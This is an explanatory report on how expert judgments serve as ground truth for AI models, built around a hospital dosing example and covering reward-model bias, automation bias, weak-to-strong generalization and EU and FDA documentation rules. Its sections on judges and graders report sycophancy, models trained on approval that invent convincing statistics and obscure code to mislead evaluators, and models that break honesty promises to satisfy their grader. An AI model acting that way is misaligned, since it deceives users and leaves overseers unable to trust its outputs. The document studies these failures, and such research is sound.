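A pharmacist who wants to help her patients and is good at it acts the same in every possible situation as one who wants to harm them and always fails, so we can't distinguish them by collecting more demonstrations. Other absurd explanations fit her behavior equally well. She might have no goal and just follow fixed habits, or her only goal might be to do exactly what she does, in which case she never makes a mistake.

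Armstrong and Mindermann show that favouring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help, because adding a minus sign to a good planner makes it perverse but barely more complicated. The true explanation may even be more complicated than the absurd ones, since it has to describe all of the person's real biases.

They conclude that the method needs assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong, and that nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour. Some are hardly controversial, such as the assumption that pharmacists usually do better than chance at helping patients. The reversed ratings in Pan and colleagues' experiments are a simple version of the same problem, and one check by an expert corrected them.

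Another approach is to learn people's typical mistakes on tasks with known goals, then apply that knowledge to other tasks. This assumes people make the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of tasks. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried learning biases from simulated demonstrators. Learning them could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the learned approximation of planning introduced errors that outweighed the benefit.

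In practice, the argument matters more for small, regular deviations, since nobody needs to rule out pharmacists who secretly want to harm their patients. If a pharmacist always gives patients over 80 slightly less than the table recommends, she may be deliberately cautious or may have misread the table. A model should copy the caution but not the misreading, yet both produce the same answers. The hospital group can ask her for her reason, ideally when she writes the answer. Her explanation is also behaviour, so believing it means also assuming that she is honest and knows her own reasons, but this is a far safer assumption than any the group could make from the doses alone.

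### Choosing between the options

The choice between filtering, weighting and modelling flawed demonstrations depends on how much good data would be left after filtering, what the group knows about the flaws, and whether the flawed demonstrations contain anything worth keeping.

| Option | When it is preferable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | An expert can find the right answer at reasonable cost | A dose from an outdated table |
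| Drop | Enough similar good demonstrations remain, or the action is dangerous to copy | A recording in which the needle touches the table |
| Weight | Quality is uncertain, and better demonstrations cover the same situations | Answers by a pharmacist with a mediocre score on check items |
| Mark as flawed | The flaw is known and widespread, and dropping would leave too little | Well-explained answers that nearly all use the outdated table |
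| Infer the goal | The goal is easier to state than to demonstrate, and someone can justify a model of the errors | Shaky needle movements towards a known target |

The group should mainly correct or drop the wrong dosing answers. If about 4% of the 2,000 answers are wrong, dropping them all would still leave more than 1,900, so keeping them and marking them as wrong would add the risk of hidden triggers for little gain. The group should correct any wrong answer on a rare subject rather than drop it.

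The robot recordings need more experimentation. The group can drop recordings that show dangerous actions, keep recoveries as a separate type, and try selecting from the rest by score. If a robot trained on the selected recordings does no better than one trained on everything, the group should keep all the safe recordings and spend its time recording new demonstrations of the steps where the robot fails.

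Inferring experts' goals is rarely worth the trouble when the experts can explain them. It makes more sense for old recordings whose makers nobody can reach, provided the group can test the inferred goal on cases with a known right answer.

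## Experts judging the outputs of a trained model

Once the hospital group has a trained model, its pharmacists can judge the model's drafts instead of writing answers. They can score a draft, pick the better of two, or approve one for the ward. A model trained to imitate the pharmacists' answers repeats their mistakes about as often as they make them. A model trained on their judgments moves towards whatever they like or fail to notice, and its answers can end up far from anything they would have written.

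### How training magnifies a judge's preferences

Experts cannot score every output during training, so a reward model fitted to a sample of their verdicts predicts the scores. Suppose a ward doctor's question contains a mistaken assumption, which the model can either accept or correct. If the two drafts are equally well written and the pharmacists prefer the agreeable one in 55% of comparisons, its score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Developers normally penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, training then ends at:

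new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score / β)

If the model originally agreed half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise to about 7.4 to 1, so it agrees 88% of the time. With a β of 0.05, it agrees 98% of the time.

Real preference data contain this bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes how Sharma and colleagues analysed data from Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models more agreeable at the expense of truth, which is known as sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that most of the evidence is observational and does not cleanly separate the possible causes.

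Reward models have many other biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists studies in which they favoured long answers, overconfident answers, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. It argues that correcting one bias at a time shifts training pressure to others. Some biases come from the judges and some from the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), four reward models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did, but diverged from people's preferences on vague or overly technical answers.

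Before training, the hospital group could check for such biases by taking 50 verified answers, writing a more confident version of each with the same dose, and counting how often the pharmacists prefer the confident version. But 50 pairs have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a 55% preference would go unnoticed. Detecting it reliably takes about 800 pairs. A bias too small for an ordinary check to find can still dominate the trained model.

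### Approval without correctness

Sycophancy became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes probably caused the problem together by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

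Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests looked good, none of them measured sycophancy, and the users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI now says that releasing it was the wrong decision, and has committed to blocking releases because of such doubts even when test results look good. Ratings from ward staff could mislead the hospital group in the same way. A nurse might rate an answer highly because it confirms the dose she has already prepared, even if that dose is wrong.

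An earlier experiment suggested that training a model on human approval also makes its errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models trained on human judgments. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had observed that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

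Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students then judged outputs from before and after this training, without being told which were which. The readers had 3 minutes per answer, and the students had 10 minutes per program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
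| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The trained question-answering model invented convincing statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

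These findings are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions never received the passage, so these models could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases.

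Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy fell back almost to chance but the reward gaming did not return, so the original effect is fragile. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

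At most, the experiment shows what can happen when a model cannot find the right answer and its reward does not depend on correctness, so that it can gain approval only by sounding convincing. The hospital group would create these conditions if it trained its model on questions that omit the patient's weight and had pharmacists judge the drafts from the text alone. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

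### Models that follow the grader

A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by fine-tuning on invented documents in which the grader and the developers favor different behavior. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse.

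Each copy then faced programming tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they said that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the documents therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the course of training.

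Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to choose the grader's supposed style over that of users or developers, although the trend varied between tests. In another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points. The graders in these experiments were automated, and released models also receive safety training, so the results apply only partly to a model that pharmacists judge.

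Still, the hospital group should prepare for a milder form of the problem. If its pharmacists always check the dose but seldom check for interactions with other drugs, the model may become more reliable on doses while still missing interactions. To detect this, the group can keep a few criteria out of the training reward and use them only for testing. If scores rise on the rewarded criteria but not on the others, the model has probably learned to satisfy the marking scheme rather than to give better answers overall.

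### How experts grade models now

Some developers now invest heavily in expert grading. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's collection of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. The experts who wrote them had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Each task then went through at least three human reviews.

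For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's and gave detailed reasons for their rankings. The files were unlabeled, but the blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Removing these signs would have changed the work the experts were judging.

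Grading of this quality takes a lot of expert time. The researchers took three outputs per task from each model and had three experts grade each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model would take about 2,000 hours if the experts made each comparison separately.

Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. To see what this means for accuracy, suppose that one of the two pieces of work is always better and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

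q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

The solution is q ≈ 0.82. By the same reasoning, the automated grader would be right about 75% of the time, so a difference of 5 points in agreement corresponds to nearly 8 points in accuracy. If attractive slides bias the experts in the same direction, both estimates are too high. Patwardhan and colleagues say their graders often considered style and appearance as well as correctness.

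In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, doctors set the scoring criteria and the language model GPT-4.1 applies them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 scenarios with 48,000 criteria. GPT-4.1's verdicts matched doctors' verdicts about as often as doctors' verdicts matched each other's. That is a modest standard, because doctors disagreed on more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed.

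Even with equal agreement, a grading model and doctors are not interchangeable, because a single model tends to repeat the same mistake while doctors' mistakes vary. A model trained on the grader's scores can learn to exploit that mistake. GPT-4.1 also graded its own answers, since it was one of the models tested. The hospital group could let a model grade most drafts, as long as two pharmacists independently grade a random sample and the group compares the results for each criterion.

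HealthBench also suggests that doctors may be losing their advantage as judges. According to The Decoder, in September 2024 doctors could still improve models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, the unedited answers of GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than doctors' answers.

### AI critiques and automation bias

A second model can help an expert judge by pointing out possible errors. In *DeepFact*, experts who reviewed models' objections over three rounds became much more accurate on planted errors. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on AI critiques had not tested them on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

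AI can also find the cases that most need an expert. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models apply an early labelling guideline to 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. They measured the models' disagreement on each remark as

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where n is the number of models and p is the share that chose a given label. With six models, D is 0 if all of them agree, 0.39 if they split three to three, and 1 if each chooses a different label.

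Experts then used the disputed remarks to help a model revise the guideline. When they labelled the remarks themselves and explained why, models applying the new guideline matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time. The match was at most 60.5% when experts instead answered questions about the disputes, and 57.8% with a guideline that experts had spent six months revising. Labelling with reasons also worked better than editing a model's draft revisions. Two automatic methods without expert input did worse than the original guideline. The experts were most useful when they made the decisions themselves, which is a reason not to limit the pharmacists to approving drafts.

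Advice from a model can also make a judge less accurate. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following incorrect advice from missing problems that the machine did not flag.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI use, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases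 with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

Experience reduces experts' tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which encouraged trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the figures do not apply directly to practice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of radiography, found that incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students.

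In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. Time pressure did not make switches that introduced errors more common, but estimates made under it appeared to be further from the truth.

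*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, checked whether physicians had adopted a chatbot's content in their clinical notes. It found that notes from consultations with and without the chatbot were almost indistinguishable. This suggests that physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison would not reveal a few cases in which a physician followed bad advice.

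### Explanations, citations and warnings

Showing experts an explanation may not protect them from a model's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the system showed visual explanations. The explanation's format also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than solving the problem alone.

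Citations can mislead experts, even though they are meant to make checking easier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a model's answers with sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

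| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

The lower row covers only 48 decisions, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources gave support. Physicians who already believed the answer may have read the sources more generously. Even so, a pharmacist who sees a dosing reference under a wrong answer should check both that the page contains the dose and that it applies to this patient.

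A warning based on other models may help experts judge a model's outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another randomised trial, 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which part of the warning worked, and the light could stay green if all the models shared a mistake.

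### Recording one's own answer first

The simplest protection is to have judges record their own answers before seeing the model's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance in people. It does not fully prevent over-reliance, since the physicians who abandoned 23 right answers had all recorded their own answers first. But it does show which verdicts the judges changed after seeing the model's answer.

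*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US clinicians saw a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after giving their own answers. Those who saw it first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the clinicians who saw the model's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

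Answering first also took slightly longer, 688 seconds per case instead of 631. This difference could be due to chance as well, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the procedure. Judging 2,000 dosing answers would take about 32 more hours at 57 extra seconds each, and about 51 more hours at 92.

Having the clinician answer first can also make the model's answer less independent. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the conversation, and the model was instructed to analyse the case before considering them. Its list of diagnoses still contained all three of the clinician's in 48% of sampled cases. When the model answered first, the overlap with clinicians' initial answers was complete in only 3%. A model that appears to confirm a clinician's answer may therefore be repeating it.

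For treating a patient, the hospital group might reasonably choose whichever order gives the best final decision. For creating ground truth, it needs verdicts that can contradict the model, and a pharmacist who has adopted the model's dose cannot supply one. The group could work in this order:

1. The pharmacist reads the question and records a dose and her confidence in it.
2. The model answers the same question in a separate session, without seeing her dose.
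3. She compares the two doses, checks the sources and records a final verdict with reasons.
4. The group keeps both of her verdicts and uses check items to count helpful and harmful changes.

If the extra hours are too expensive for the whole set, the group should follow these steps for all test answers and a random sample of training answers.

### When the model knows more than its judges

Independent verdicts are of limited use if the model is better at the task than the people judging it. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this situation by letting a weak model play the part of the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out their procedure:

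1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only reproduced its supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that makes the student more confident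 in its own predictions. This could help the student avoid learning its supervisor's mistakes, but it could also reinforce the student's own.

Researchers still disagree about why the student can surpass its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists three explanations from later work: the student can represent more than its supervisor, its training includes stronger constraints against fitting every label, or training stops before the student absorbs the supervisor's errors. The paper's own explanation is that the number of examples the supervisor labels affects whether the student retains more of the useful signal or more of the noise.

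Weak-to-strong generalization can fail when the supervisor labels unfamiliar material, as an expert does outside her speciality. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image models on 19 kinds of image corruption, and the student did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of them. Selecting the more reliable labels from a noisy set may help, and *DC-W2S* (2026) does this to train models for biological reasoning.

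The hospital group still has to check its pharmacists. A strong model that has read the current guideline might learn to follow labels based on an outdated table, or it might depart from some of them. The group could not tell which had happened from its pharmacists' verdicts alone, because calculating the PGR requires correct labels.

### Replacing opinion with outcomes or proofs

The group should use an independent check wherever one is available at a reasonable cost, starting with the types of decisions its pharmacists handle badly on check items.

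| Question for the judge | Better evidence than an opinion | What still needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dose calculation right? | A program that repeats the calculation | Whether the formula suits the patient |
| Does an antibiotic dose keep the blood level in range? | A laboratory measurement | Whether the target range suits the patient |
| Does a dosing program work? | Many tests that the model has not seen | Whether the tests cover the dangerous cases |
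| Does a theorem follow from its assumptions? | Proof-checking software | Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning |
| Is a warning clear to a frightened patient? | Asking patients to explain it back | Whether the warning is accurate and complete |

An incomplete automated check is no safer than a rushed human judge. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment relied on such a check, which used only two simple tests, while the full set averaged 34 per problem.

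Patient outcomes have a different weakness. Many patients recover despite a poor dose, and some suffer harm despite a good one. If one accepted dose harms 5% of patients and another harms 2%, a trial needs about 600 patients on each dose to detect the difference reliably. Until someone runs that trial, the group has to rely on expert judgement and the guideline.

Proof-checking software shows immediately whether a proof is valid, however confidently it is written. But it checks the proof only against the formal statement it is given. If someone leaves a condition out of the statement or adds one that makes the problem trivial, the software will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A mathematician can catch this by reading the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

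## Records, standards and legal duties

A doctor who relies on the dosing model cannot repeat the pharmacists' tests, audits and adjudications. She has to trust the hospital group's account of them, or trust that a regulator has checked it. As of December 2026, outsiders have a legal right to little of this information, although the European Union has adopted duties that start in 2027 and 2028.

### Article 10 and errors in the data

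The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the only AI medical devices that can avoid this label are the narrow group whose makers may certify them without an outside assessor. A model that proposes doses would probably count as a medical device, but EU device law is more lenient on software that a hospital builds for its own use, so the hospital group would need legal advice.

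Article 10 covers the data for training, validation (choosing a model's settings) and testing. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system, must manage labelling and annotation properly, state its assumptions about what the data measure, and look for biases and gaps. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. The Commission's non-binding summary of the article omits the qualifier and describes the data as free of errors, a standard that hardly any large set of expert answers could meet. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* reproduces an explanatory passage of the Act that extends these requirements to the labels.

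Article 10 does not mention experts. A provider can decide how many people answer each question, how to test them, how much they should agree and what error rate is acceptable. It is also unclear how much effort "the best extent possible" requires. The hospital group could find more errors by having two more pharmacists check every answer, but this would take 667 hours at 10 minutes per check, and the article doesn't settle whether a regulator could expect it.

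A planned European standard, prEN 18284, is meant to answer some of these questions. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, says the standard will include methods for measuring whether data are correct, complete and representative. It was still a project in August 2026. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. Davenport (2025), convenor of the responsible working group, outlined an earlier draft of prEN 18284 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. That draft had separate chapters for raw data and annotations, the second of which covered bias and deliberate tampering. Davenport also appealed for more contributors, especially on managing data sets.

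### Who can see the data

Providers of high-risk systems must also keep technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, this includes where the data came from, how the provider selected them, the labelling procedures and the cleaning methods. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. A provider could satisfy the wording on labelling by describing its procedure, without giving the experts' error rate.

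The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the national authorities that supervise products on the market full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as their work requires it. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and the data and documents have proved insufficient. They must keep what they see confidential.

A hospital that buys a system gets much less. aai-institute's *Data documentation* links good data records to Article 13, which covers the information providers give to deployers, the organisations that use a system. It requires relevant information about the data sets only where appropriate. It does not entitle the buyer to inspect the data, and none of these provisions gives patients access either.

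### Article 14 and the people who oversee the system

The European Commission's *Article 14* concerns the people who supervise a system in use, who may not be the experts who supplied its data. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that these people can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. It requires a second opinion only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so it does not require one for a drug dose. At least two competent people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

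Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since flawed recommendations lowered physicians' scores in the Pakistani trial despite their training. Laux and Ruschemeier also write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for reducing the bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider could build in a warning and leave it to the hospital to give its pharmacists enough time to check each draft.

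The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse the cases in which people override a system. These records are useful for monitoring, but the hospital group should be careful about training on the drafts that pharmacists approve. Suppose 50 of the system's 1,000 drafts contain a wrong dose and the pharmacists catch 30. If every approved draft becomes a training example, the training set will include 20 wrong doses that a pharmacist approved. Approved drafts therefore need the same audit as answers that pharmacists write themselves.

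### When the EU duties start

Neither Article 10 nor Article 14 applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date, partly because the supporting standards were late. It left the wording on errors unchanged. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III
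- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices

A system already in use by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the hospital group is private and introduces its model in early 2028, it might not have to comply with either article for years.

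The rules for medical devices could change again. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product laws give equal protection. Where they do, providers can skip the overlapping duties, which could include parts of Articles 10 and 14. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that might exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements altogether.

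### ISO/IEC 5259

Organisations that want a procedure now can use ISO/IEC 5259, a series of voluntary international standards on data quality for machine learning. Its parts cover terms, quality measures, management, processes and governance. Part 4, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), deals with processes. Its chapter on labelling goes in order through specifications, participants' roles, tools, task setup and assignment, process control, and checking and revising the results. Another chapter covers data for reinforcement learning, including how to record them.

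Part 4 offers general approaches for organisations of any type or size. The hospital group can use it to make sure somebody is responsible for each step, but must set its own pass mark for pharmacists and its own limit on wrong answers. Labelling is also a narrower task than writing an answer or steering a robot, and none of Part 4's headings mentions expert demonstrations. European standards bodies adopted Part 4 in 2025, but adoption alone does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

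### US device reviews and STARD-AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, calls the ground truth in a device study the reference standard. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that makers explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If the standard rests on clinicians' opinions, makers should describe the grading protocol, how they combined or adjudicated the opinions, and how much the clinicians varied from each other and from their own earlier verdicts. FDA guidance does not bind makers, and this draft sets no minimum panel size or level of agreement.

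In 2025, Sounderajah and colleagues published STARD-AI, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic AI systems. It builds on the 2015 STARD checklist for diagnostic studies, with 18 new or modified items. Under the 2015 items, researchers should already describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, justify the choice, and say whether the people who set it had seen the results of the test under study. These items cover only reporting, so researchers can comply fully even if their ground truth came from a single grader, as long as they disclose this.

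### What studies of eye-imaging devices reported

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the published evidence for 36 AI devices that analyse images of the eye, all approved in the EU, Australia or the United States. It found 131 studies, which used 167 data sets to measure diagnostic accuracy. In most of these sets, people graded the same images that the device received.

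| Graders per data set | Data sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29 | 17% |
| Two | 43 | 26% |
| Three or more | 41 | 25% |
| Not stated | 54 | 32% |

For about a third of the data sets in the review, readers cannot find out how many people decided the right answer. The 2015 STARD checklist requires a reference standard to be described in enough detail for others to repeat it, which is impossible without this information. A team may have used a good panel and described it badly, so the missing information does not prove that the grading was poor. The review counts each use of a data set separately, so one badly documented public collection can appear several times.

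Methods of adjudication varied just as much. When two or more graders disagreed, some teams had them discuss the case, some took a majority vote, some sent the image round again until everyone agreed, and others asked a senior clinician to decide. Some teams with a single grader adjudicated only the images on which the grader and the device disagreed. This can make the device seem more accurate than it is, because any errors it shares with the grader stay in the ground truth.

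The studies gave some description of the graders for 84% of the data sets, usually their profession. The graders' experience was often unclear because many studies described them only as "trained graders", "experienced graders" or "experts". These terms do not show whether the graders had done this particular task before or how accurate they were at it.

Regulators may have seen evidence that has not been published. Ong and colleagues found no published evidence of performance for 7 of the 36 devices, and 18 of the 28 manufacturers did not answer their questions. The researchers found details of the trials behind an approval only in the FDA's published summaries. All three devices with US authorisation had been tested in prospective trials at several sites, whereas several EU approvals rested on existing data.

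### A model record for the pharmacists' answers

The hospital group can do better with a single page. The record for each answer shows who wrote it and from what information, while a record for the whole set shows an outsider how good the answers are. With invented figures, it could look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data set and purpose | Dosing answers, version 1.0, for training a model whose drafts a pharmacist approves |
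| Experts | 12 pharmacists from four hospitals, with 3 to 22 years of experience; three specialise in kidney disease and one in newborns |
| How the group tested them | 16 candidates each answered 40 check items, with a pass mark of 34; the 12 who passed scored 34 to 39; an outside pharmacist confirmed the answer key |
| Guideline and sources | Guideline version 1.2; all 12 used the 2026 dosing table |
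| Agreement before adjudication | Two pharmacists judged 300 answers and gave the same verdict on 85% (kappa 0.31); 91% of acceptances and 40% of rejections matched |
| Adjudication | 45 disputes: 20 slips, 17 unclear rules, 8 real differences of opinion; the answers in the last group now give both accepted doses |
| Audited error rate | 6 of 300 random answers wrong after corrections: 2.0% (95% interval 0.9% to 4.3%); auditors caught 24 of 30 planted errors, so the best estimate is 2.5% |
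| Items dropped | 41 of 2,000: 18 lacked a weight that nobody could recover, 14 concerned drugs the hospitals no longer use, 9 contained undisclosed chatbot text |
| Known gaps | 60 answers about children, only three of them about newborns; none about dialysis at home |
| Next re-examination | 1 October 2027, or within 30 days of any change to the dosing table; the chief pharmacist is responsible |

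The agreement figure has to be calculated from the experts' verdicts before adjudication, because afterwards every answer has one verdict and the figure would be 100% by definition. The reasons for dropping items matter because a group can lower its error rate by removing every question on which its experts disagree, but the set would then lack the hard cases that the model will have to handle on the wards.

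The gaps should affect how the hospitals use the model. Because the group has only three answers about newborns, it has good reason to send all questions about newborns to a pharmacist, whatever the overall error rate.

The re-examination date is needed because a correct answer can become wrong when its source changes. If the dosing table changes for one antibiotic, the group has to correct the answers based on the old table and update the test set at the same time. Otherwise, the test will mark the new dose as an error, and a model that gives it will score lower than one that gives the old dose.

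### Process and correctness

One objection to these records is that they prove only that people followed a process. If the 2026 dosing table were out of date for one group of drugs, every entry in the record could be true and the doses for those drugs would still be wrong. Keeping records can also take up time that staff would otherwise spend checking answers.

The usual reply is that records make outside checks possible. *TechOps* (2025), which provides documentation templates for the AI Act, argues that structured documentation supports audits and regulatory oversight. In the example, the entry on sources would lead an inspector to the dosing table. Without that entry, she would have to work out from the doses alone that all 12 pharmacists had relied on the same page.

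Records are easier to verify when they contain results as well as procedures. An inspector with access to the data can test a reported error rate of 2.5% on a fresh sample, but she cannot repeat the work behind a statement such as "two experts reviewed each answer". If she checks 100 random answers against the current guideline and finds ten wrong, the reported rate is almost certainly too low, because a true rate of 2.5% would produce ten or more errors in fewer than one in a thousand such samples.

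Companies that publish honest records are also at a disadvantage as long as publication is voluntary. A company that reports a 2.5% error rate may look worse to a buyer than a competitor that says only that experts labelled its data. Ong and colleagues suggest that regulators could require makers to publish their clinical evidence. Until regulators do, a hospital can require, as a condition of purchase, that the maker report the audited error rate and its interval and let the hospital re-check a random sample.
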